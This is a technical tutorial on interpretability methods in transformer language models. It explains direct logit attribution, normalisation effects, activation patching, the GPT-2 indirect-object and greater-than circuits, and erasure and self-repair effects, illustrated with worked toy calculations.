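# Activation steering and direct logit attribution as interpretability tools

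## How a language model computes a token, and what circuit analysis asks

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain those outputs by what happens inside the network, and direct logit attribution and activation steering are two of its common tools. Direct logit attribution measures how much one part of the model directly adds to the score of a possible next token. In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state while it runs and observes how its behaviour changes. Both tools rely on the fact that the parts of a transformer, the architecture of almost every current language model, pass information along by adding vectors to a shared running total.

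*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which any English speaker would complete with "Mary". OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. Many interpretability researchers have worked on it, in large part because it has only 12 layers and is very small by present standards.

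### From prompt to probabilities

The model's tokeniser splits the prompt into 14 tokens. The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, called the token embedding, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model updates at each position. The model will compute the next token from the last of these 14 vectors, at the final "to". At first that vector holds only the word "to" and its place in the sentence, so any information about Mary has to come from other positions.

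Attention heads bring it there. Each layer has 12 of them, working in parallel. At each position a head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix that training has fixed, and adds the weighted sum to the stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head's output at position $i$ is

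$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ (after a rescaling step called layer normalisation), $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the source of the residual-stream view, stress that the formula separates two matters: the weights settle where information comes from, and the matrix settles what the head passes on. In a copying head, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe it, the matrix turns a signal that some word is present into a push towards producing that word. Wang and colleagues found three late heads of this sort, which they called name movers. At the final "to", these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the name that should come next.

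Each layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) runs after its heads and works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, then passes each number through a nonlinear function to get the activation of one neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector. The MLP multiplies each of these vectors by its neuron's activation and adds the results to the stream.

After all 12 layers have run, the model normalises the final state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax operation turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same constant to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Across 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John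 type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the correct name and the other one. On a single prompt, a gap of that size makes "Mary" $e^{3.56}$, or about 35, times as probable as "John". The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "to". The logit difference doesn't depend on the scores of those words, so it isolates the choice between the two names.

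### The final state is a sum

No component ever overwrites the residual stream. A later component can cancel what an earlier one wrote, but only by adding the opposite vector. So the final state at the last position is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output}) + \sum_{\text{layers}} (\text{MLP output})$$

For GPT-2 small, that comes to 157 vectors, ignoring some constant bias terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Each MLP output can be split further into the contributions of its 3,072 neurons. If the final normalisation's scale is held fixed, each vector adds its own term to every logit, because matrix multiplication distributes over addition.

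The equation shows exactly what each component added on this prompt, but not why. Attention weights and neuron activations depend nonlinearly on what earlier components added, so deleting one head in an early layer changes the outputs of many later components.

Some recent models also depart from the plain sum. The ordinary design adds every update with a weight of one, as the formulas in *Loopback Transformer* (2026) show. Attention Residuals replaces these fixed weights with ones that the model computes from the content of the updates. The Chinese developer Moonshot built its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on this design, as Kimi (2026) announced. The open-weight model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead carries several residual streams side by side and mixes them between layers with learned matrices. A researcher should still be able to break the final state into contributions in either design,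 but the GPT-2 formula has to be changed to include the weights or mixing matrices that applied on that particular prompt.

### Directions, features and the linear representation hypothesis

A residual state in GPT-2 small is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector whose length is ignored, and the dot product of a state with a unit vector in that direction measures how far the state extends along it. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input, such as a noun being plural or the text being in French, that the network represents, usually as a direction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah admits that a satisfying definition is hard to give. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation breaks up, because that leaves room for units that humans have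 no word for.

Single neurons are often poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of the few that are active on it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) discusses one with 13 million features. It had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude, the model under study, could also answer questions about street intersections there, from which Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. Features also depend on the dictionary, since a different one may divide the same activations differently.

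The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts are directions in activation space, combined by addition and scaled by intensity. Anthropic give its two parts names. Under composition as addition, the vector for two concepts present together is the sum of the vectors for each. Under intensity as scaling, a concept that is present more strongly keeps its direction and gets a longer vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the first part by writing a hidden state as a sum of concept vectors. With intensities put in, this becomes

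$$h = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + \dots + s_n v_n$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $s_i$ its strength. A state that registers "plural" faintly and "French" strongly might be $0.5\,v_{\text{plural}} + 3\,v_{\text{French}}$.

The linear representation hypothesis has no agreed formulation, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The difference matters a good deal in practice, because a single counterexample refutes the strong version, but most papers that invoke the hypothesis need only something like the weak one, which is much harder to refute.

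### Probes, ablation and activation patching

To test whether a state carries a particular property, researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations while the model stays fixed. Results can depend on how the researcher describes the property. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were 62–75% accurate, while probes trained to distinguish "my" discs from "your" discs reached 99%.

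Even 99% probe accuracy shows only that the information can be extracted. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that its later computation uses. A probe alone can't distinguish the two, so a researcher has to intervene in the computation to find out whether the information is used.

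In ablation, the bluntest change, the researcher removes a component or direction and observes the effect on the output. Setting it to zero is simple but somewhat arbitrary, since later components may depend on its usual average value, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps whatever the head contributes to any sentence with that structure.

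Activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting, for instance, one MLP's output with the saved version. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", that MLP's output carries information about which landmark the prompt names. It need not carry information about English or locations in general, because those are the same in both prompts.

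What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying an activation from the corrupted prompt into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary. Copying from the clean prompt into the corrupted run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show that these two tests can give opposite results. If an output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring either one alone has no effect, so an experimenter who only restores would miss both. If A or B alone is enough, corrupting one at a time does no damage, and an experimenter who only corrupts would conclude that neither matters.

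### What circuit analysis looks for

Researchers who do circuit analysis use such interventions to find out which components produce a behaviour, how they connect, and what they compute together. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation graph. The nodes are typically attention heads and MLPs, and the edges represent information passing between them.

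For the Mary prompt, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that carries out a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. At the second "John", one group of heads attends back to the first "John" and writes a signal that the name is a repeat. At the final "to", a second group uses this signal to reduce the name movers' attention to "John", so the name movers copy "Mary".

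A story like this needs checking, and the usual check is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. Mueller and colleagues score the result as

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's logit difference, and 0 means that it recovers none of it. Wang and colleagues used a related measure, along with tests for missing and superfluous heads, and their circuit failed the hardest of these. They also left the MLPs outside the analysis. Yet when they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model now favoured the wrong name. The 26 heads are a good account of how information moves between positions in this task. They are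 not a complete account of how GPT-2 small does it.

Finding an algorithm is a different task from finding the variables it works on. Olah compares a network to a compiled computer program, with parameters as the instructions and activations as the memory. A line such as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for, and a complete list of what a program keeps in memory would not show how the program uses it.

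In the Mary circuit, Wang and colleagues found that the signal steering the name movers away from "John" has two parts, one for which name is repeated and one for its position. They then patched in signals from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two Johns. The logit difference barely moved, from 3.56 to 3.57, which suggests that the stored position is relative and not a count from the start of the text. They knew which heads were involved in computing this variable but could not fully explain how the model does this.

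Mueller and colleagues divided their benchmark the same way, with one track for locating circuits and another for locating the variables that a model stores. Different methods did best on each track. On the variables track, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw dimensions of the activation vector, while a supervised method that searches for a direction or subspace matching a named variable did best. Good performance on one track evidently does not guarantee good performance on the other, which affects what to expect from a tool that handles single vectors.

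Direct logit attribution measures how much one component directly contributes to a token's logit. The researcher runs the model unchanged on a prompt, takes the vector that the component added to the residual stream, and multiplies it by the unembedding. In activation steering, the researcher adds a vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the activations at some layer. The later layers then compute on the altered activations, and the researcher compares the output with that of an ordinary run. On the Mary prompt, attribution could show how much a name mover directly raised the logit for "Mary" relative to "John", and steering could test whether moving the activations along a supposed "John is the repeat" direction changes which name the model outputs.

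## Direct logit attribution: the definition and the calculation

Because the final residual state is a sum of component outputs, direct logit attribution can multiply each part by the unembedding separately. Let $u_t$ be the column of the unembedding that belongs to token $t$, and let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the vectors that the $n$ components added at the last position. Leaving the final normalisation aside for now, the logit of $t$ is the dot product of the final state with $u_t$:

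$$\text{logit}_t = x_{\text{final}} \cdot u_t = (c_1 + \dots + c_n) \cdot u_t = c_1 \cdot u_t + \dots + c_n \cdot u_t$$

Component $i$'s direct logit attribution for $t$ is the term $c_i \cdot u_t$. It is positive if the component's output points partly along $u_t$, negative if it points partly the other way, and zero if the two are at right angles. One ordinary run of the model gives all the terms, so the method takes much less computation than ablation or patching, which need a fresh run for every component tested.

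### Why researchers compare two tokens

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a component can have a large attribution for "Mary" without affecting any probabilities. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models respond to ablation, therefore centres the logits by subtracting the vocabulary's average logit from each one. This removes any change that applies equally to the whole vocabulary. But a component that raised every first name equally would still have a high attribution for "Mary", even though it wouldn't make "Mary" more likely relative to "John".

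To isolate that choice, the researcher subtracts a component's attribution for "John" from its attribution for "Mary". The dot product makes this easy:

$$c \cdot u_{\text{Mary}} - c \cdot u_{\text{John}} = c \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

It is enough to subtract the two unembedding vectors once and take the dot product of every component with the result.

Consider a toy model whose residual stream has three dimensions and whose only components are an embedding, two heads and an MLP. Let $u_{\text{Mary}} = (2, 1, 1)$ and $u_{\text{John}} = (0, 2, 1)$, so that the Mary-minus-John direction is $(2, -1, 0)$. Head A writes $(1.5, 0, 1)$, and its contribution to the logit difference is $2 \times 1.5 - 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 3$. The others work the same way:

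| Component | Output | To "Mary" | To "John" | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Head A | (1.5, 0, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Head B | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| MLP | (0.5, 0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | (2, 1.5, 0) | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The embedding raises the logits of both "Mary" and "John" by 2, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The MLP leaves the "Mary" logit unchanged and favours "Mary" only by lowering the "John" logit. A researcher who looked only at the "Mary" logit would have concluded that the embedding helps the model choose "Mary" and that the MLP doesn't.

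Choosing the rival token takes some judgement. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), annotated code from a software library that carries out these calculations, describes choosing the tokens as "both important and difficult" and suggests also checking a component's effect on the whole vocabulary. In the Mary task, for example, the Mary-minus-John difference can't show whether some third word beat both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on this task is 79.7%, while Wang and colleagues found that the correct name outscored the other name in 99.3% of sentences. The two studies used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but part of the gap probably comes from prompts on which a third word won.

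### Freezing the final normalisation

In a real model the final state goes through layer normalisation before it reaches the unembedding:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the state's coordinates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors learned in training, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, a common variant, leaves out the subtraction of $\mu$. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division by $\sigma$ is the same for all inputs, so a researcher can fold those steps into the unembedding in advance. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole state, the division makes each component's output affect how much the model scales every other component's output, so the logit no longer splits cleanly into separate terms.

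The usual remedy is to record the value of $\sigma$ on the prompt in question and treat it as a constant:

$$\text{attribution}_t(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, c \cdot \tilde{u}_t$$

where $\tilde{u}_t$ is the unembedding vector after the folding. The terms again add up to the logit that the model produced, apart from a constant that comes from $\beta$ and belongs to no component. If $\sigma$ is 2 in the toy model, all the contributions halve, to 0, 1.5, −0.75 and 0.5, with a total of 1.25. These numbers have a direct reading as odds. A total of 1.25 makes "Mary" $e^{1.25}$, or about 3.5, times as probable as "John", and head A's share of 1.5 multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

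Freezing $\sigma$ gives a faithful breakdown of the logit on this run, but it doesn't show how much the logit would change if a component's vector were missing from the final state, because $\sigma$ would then be different. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) defines the direct effect as this change, calculated by subtracting the component's output from the final state, normalising again and comparing the logits. To see the difference in the toy model, suppose that $\sigma$ is always 0.8 times the length of the state. The full state has length 2.5, so $\sigma$ is 2, as above.

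| Component | Attribution with $\sigma$ frozen | Direct effect with $\sigma$ recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | −0.73 |
| Head A | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| Head B | −0.75 | −0.61 |
| MLP | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 1.25 | 0.70 |

The two numbers are close for the heads and the MLP but not for the embedding. Without the embedding, the state still has an unscaled logit difference of 2.5, but it is shorter, so the model divides by 1.26 instead of 2 and the logit difference rises to 1.98. The embedding lowered the logit difference in favor of "Mary" only by making the state longer. The recomputed effects also don't add up to 1.25, so they aren't a breakdown of the logit difference.

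Baroni and colleagues calculated both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap between them was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The same measure is 30% for the four toy components, and most of that comes from the embedding.

An error of half the true effect sounds alarming, but it matters where the error comes from. If $r$ is the final state and $\sigma'$ is the scale after component $c$ is gone, then

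$$\text{direct effect} - \text{attribution} = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)(r - c) \cdot \tilde{u}_t$$

So the gap is the change in scale times the score of everything that remains. For a single token, that remaining score can be large even when the component has little to do with the token. With a logit difference, the part that the two tokens' scores share cancels, so the error should often be smaller. The 49% figure is for single logits and is probably a poor guide to the error in an attribution for the logit difference between Mary and John.

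Baroni and colleagues also removed the source of the error by replacing each $\sigma$ in GPT-2 small with a fixed average, one normalisation at a time, and training the model a little further after each replacement. In the resulting model, attribution and direct effect agreed exactly, but prediction loss on filtered web text rose from 2.79 to 2.88. They caution that the altered model's internals are similar but not identical to the original's, so an exact attribution in the altered model is only a guide to the original.

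*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) writes out a more refined, first-order approximation, which also counts how a small addition would change $\sigma$, but then settles for the plain dot product. The first-order terms are flawed as a breakdown of the logit because they sum to zero across all the components, whatever the logit is. This happens because lengthening the whole state without changing its direction leaves the normalised state unchanged.

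Many studies skip the scaling. On a single prompt, this doesn't change how components rank, because dividing every contribution by the same positive number changes neither their order nor their signs. Skipping it can distort averages over many prompts, because $\sigma$ differs from prompt to prompt and the unscaled average gives extra weight to prompts where $\sigma$ is large.

### Heads, source tokens, neurons and features

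The same calculation works on any vector in the sum, so a researcher can choose how finely to divide the sum. For example, a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, and multiplying each term by the unembedding gives the head's contribution from each position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these contributions over two spans of the prompt to compare how much each span contributes to the first token of the answer.

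By the middle layers, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so a source position doesn't correspond exactly to a source word. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) illustrates this with the prediction "time". Suppose the vectors at two positions contribute 10 and 4 to its logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second. Then "upon" contributes $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$. *DePass* (2025) extends this calculation to the entire model. It keeps a separate vector for each input token at every layer and multiplies each one by the unembedding at the end, and the resulting terms still add up to the logit.

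An MLP neuron's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its fixed output vector with the token direction. If the toy MLP had one neuron with output vector $(0.25, 0, -0.5)$ and an activation of 2, the dot product with $(2, -1, 0)$ would be 0.5 and the contribution, before scaling, would be 1. Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the weights determine the output vector and therefore the neuron's ranking of which tokens it raises and lowers.

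GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and storing each neuron's 768-number contribution at every position takes a lot of memory. TransformerLens can avoid this by first taking the dot product of each neuron's output vector with the chosen token direction. This leaves one number per neuron, which is then multiplied by the neuron's activation at each position.

The calculation is almost the same for sparse autoencoder features. If feature $k$ of an autoencoder trained on a component's output has direction $d_k$ and activation $f_k$, its contribution to token $t$ is $f_k\, d_k \cdot u_t$, again before scaling. Calculating $d_k \cdot u_t$ for the whole vocabulary and sorting the results gives a list of the tokens that the feature most directly promotes, which researchers call its "top unembeds" and often use to help label the feature. The list doesn't include the inputs that activate the feature, so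 a sensible label also needs examples of that text. The part of the output that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct also contributes to the logits, and a list of feature contributions leaves it out.

### Where the method came from

In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to the whole residual stream at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. Elhage and colleagues used the same linear structure in 2021, but argued that the stream was not the basic object to study because it is only the sum of the outputs of heads and neurons. They instead applied the unembedding to each of these outputs separately.

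"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" mainly studies transformers with up to two layers that have attention heads but no MLPs, and it ignores layer normalisation. In a one-layer model, the weights alone are enough to trace a head's contribution to the logits back to the input tokens. The product of the embedding, the head's fixed matrix and the unembedding is a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary token, or about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry is the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to a given input token. These tables showed a lot of copying, and by the paper's summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied to a significant degree.

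For the two-layer model, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also calculates a head's "logit effect", which is the head's actual output on a piece of text multiplied by the unembedding, read at the token that came next. This is the same as present-day direct logit attribution, but without the scaling. The paper applies it to the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* to study an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Displaying the logit effect beside the attention weights shows both which tokens the head attended to and whether it helped predict the next token.

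In their study of the Mary task, Wang and colleagues applied the method to a model that nobody had built for the purpose. However, they found the heads by an intervention called path patching, and then used attribution to work out what those heads did. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching lets a patch reach only one chosen target instead of every later component. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three random names, but only along the direct path to the logits. The three name movers, in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero), stood out for raising the logit difference, and two heads in layers 10 and 11 stood out for lowering it.

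They then took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vectors of the two names. The more a name mover attended to a name, the larger its output's dot product with that name's vector, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. This supported the hypothesis that the heads copy what they attend to. The correlation could still have been specific to these sentences, so they ran a test that didn't depend on the heads' actual attention patterns. They took the residual state at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's fixed matrix to simulate the head attending only to that position, and converted the result to logits. For each of the three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

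The two heads that lowered the logit difference lower the name's logit instead of raising it. With the sign of the matrix flipped, they put the name in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues did not correct the dot products in this study for the final normalisation, but they got similar correlations from more complicated calculations that approximated it. In the abstract of the conference version, which lists 28 heads instead of 26, they credit both "causal interventions and projections". That seems fair, because patching showed which heads directly affected the output, and projection onto the unembedding showed what those heads were writing.

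### The greater-than check

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested more directly whether ignoring the normalisation leads to wrong conclusions. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible two-digit continuation is greater than 32. On average, the model put 82 percentage points more probability on valid end years than on invalid ones.

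They multiplied the outputs of individual components by the unembedding, without scaling. They call this the logit lens, but it is direct logit attribution, since it uses the outputs of individual components rather than the whole state. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 raised the logits of years after the start year. No single neuron in MLP 10 could do this, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern over the years, and the right pattern has to shift with the start year. The summed contributions of the ten most important neurons roughly reproduced the cut-off.

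To check this, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct path from these neurons to the logits, using activations from a version of the prompt with the start year 1701, and subtracted the patched logits from the original ones. Both sets of logits had gone through the real normalisation, so the difference did not depend on the shortcut. For each of the top three neurons and for the top ten together, the pattern over start and end years was essentially the same as before, and only the magnitudes differed. Patching all ten neurons at once gave the same result as adding their separate effects.

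The magnitudes were bound to differ, because the original scores were not divided by $\sigma$ and the two methods use different baselines. A patch compares a neuron's output with what it would have written for 1701, whereas an attribution compares it with an output of zero. So the check supports using attribution to find out which tokens a component promotes. It gives little support for reading the sizes literally, and Baroni and colleagues' 49% for the same model is a reason not to. Hanna and colleagues compared heatmaps by eye for a few neurons near the end of the network, though they say direct effects can also reproduce all their other unembedding results.

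### What the number does not measure

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts the main omission in one line. If a head writes $a$, and $R(a)$ is everything that later layers compute with $a$ in the stream, then, ignoring normalisation,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, a + W_U\, R(a)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. Attribution measures only $W_U\, a$. In the Mary circuit, the four heads that steer the name movers away from "John" have almost all their influence through $R(a)$. A ranking of heads by direct attribution would place them low, although the model needs them to choose the right name. The name movers would get the credit for a choice that earlier heads had made.

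A component's direct contribution can also differ greatly from its role in the computation. The attention heads in the greater-than circuit raise the logit of the start year (e.g. "32") more than that of any other token. Since the start year is a wrong answer, their direct attributions alone would suggest that the heads harm the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the heads pass the start year to the MLPs, which use it to compute which years are greater.

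Deleting a component with an attribution of 1.5 won't necessarily lower the logit difference by 1.5, because later components may respond to the deletion or may already have been cancelling part of the component's output. Anything a component writes at right angles to the chosen token direction has an attribution of zero. In the toy model, Head A added 1 to the third coordinate, which contributed nothing to the Mary-minus-John calculation, but a later layer in a larger model might have used that coordinate.

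## Direct effects, indirect effects and cancellation

In the toy model, head A contributes 3 to a logit difference of 2.5, more than any other component. How much removing A would change the model's preference for "Mary" also depends on how the other components respond. Suppose head B is in a later layer and contributes −1.5 only because it reads A's output. Removing A then removes B's contribution too, so the logit difference falls from 2.5 to 1, a change equal to half of A's attribution.

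*The Hydra Effect* separates these quantities with three definitions from causal inference. The total effect of removing A is the change in the output when all later components recompute, here −1.5. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output, here −3. The indirect effect is the change when A keeps its output but the later components write what they would have written without A, here +1.5. If the final normalisation's scale stays fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, because the output is then a sum. An attribution is the direct effect of setting a component to zero, with the sign reversed, so it predicts the total effect well only if the indirect effect is small.

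### Later heads that erase an earlier one

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components clear space in the residual stream by cancelling what earlier components wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To track how much of a component's output $b$ was still present in a later state $a$, they used the projection ratio

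$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if the state no longer extends in that direction. They ran the model on 300 samples of its training text. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 once the third layer's attention heads had run. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output.

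The six heads might have written in that direction regardless of what the early head did. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the information that the third layer's heads copy, without changing those heads' attention weights. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to the early head.

They also calculated attributions to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, at every position in 30 samples. The early head's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the later heads' contribution that depended on the early head. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of what the early head appeared to contribute. This is less than 90.7%, probably because the later heads also write in other directions that affect the logits when they read the early head's output.

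A researcher who looked only at the early head's attributions could easily be misled. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and the early head has a sizeable attribution in favour of "bottom". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution hardly changed, so the head wasn't using anything in the prompt. They found the same with three other prompts. Replacing the input did strongly affect the heads with the largest attributions on these prompts.

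This replacement test shows that the head's contribution doesn't depend on the prompt, but it doesn't show that the contribution is erased. A head that always wrote the same vector would also pass the test, and that vector would raise the logit of "bottom" if no later component cancelled it. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios and, as Janiak and colleagues point out, covers one head in one small model.

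### Self-repair after an ablation

Ablating a component often lowers the correct token's logit by less than the component's direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls this shortfall self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

*The Hydra Effect* measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The study compared each layer's direct effect on the model's top token to the total effect of ablating the layer, which meant replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation should also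 disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues had already seen "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the name when the name movers are ablated. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. DeepMind trained its model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

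A backup head that starts contributing and an eraser that stops erasing can have the same effect on the logit, but they imply different things about the original attribution. Suppose the toy model has another head, C, which normally contributes nothing to the logit difference. The table compares the original case, in which B writes only because it reads A, with one in which B writes regardless of A and C is a backup for A.

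| Component | Ordinary run | A removed, B was responding to A | A removed, C is a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Head C | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| MLP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

Both cases produce the same attributions in the ordinary run and the same fall of 1.5 when A is ablated. If B was responding to A, then B was already cancelling half of A's contribution in the ordinary run, and the attribution of 3 overstates A's net effect. If C is a backup, A did contribute 3 in the ordinary run, and the ablation understates that contribution. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to recalculate the attributions after the ablation.

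Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and measured the effects over a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers were partly self-repaired on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. So no fixed correction can convert a head's attribution into its total effect.

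In several models, a small number of neurons accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP. Many of them had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less once an attention head was ablated. The neurons involved depended on the prompt. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from later components. As with the toy model's embedding, removing a head usually makes the final state shorter, so the normalisation enlarges what remains. Suppose a token's logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but if the normalisation then enlarges that by 2%, the logit is 14.79. It has fallen by only 0.21, less than half of the head's direct effect.

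Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head contributes most. They treat this figure as a rough indication. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount than 30% of the direct effect.

They first assumed that models were deliberately repairing themselves, but the normalisation result made them more cautious. An ablation can put the model into a state that no text would produce, and some apparent repair may be only a side effect of that. They also suggest that some heads do a job only if no earlier head has done it. In support, they found heads whose direct effect shrinks when their own output is added to their input. But induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, so this can't be how all heads work.

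### Counting the components behind a prediction

Because so many contributions cancel, the number of components behind a prediction depends on how they are counted. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components, made up of its neurons and its attention channels (one for each of the 64 dimensions in each head). For 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, he calculated every component's attribution to the predicted token and counted how many of the largest attributions it took to reach 90% of the total.

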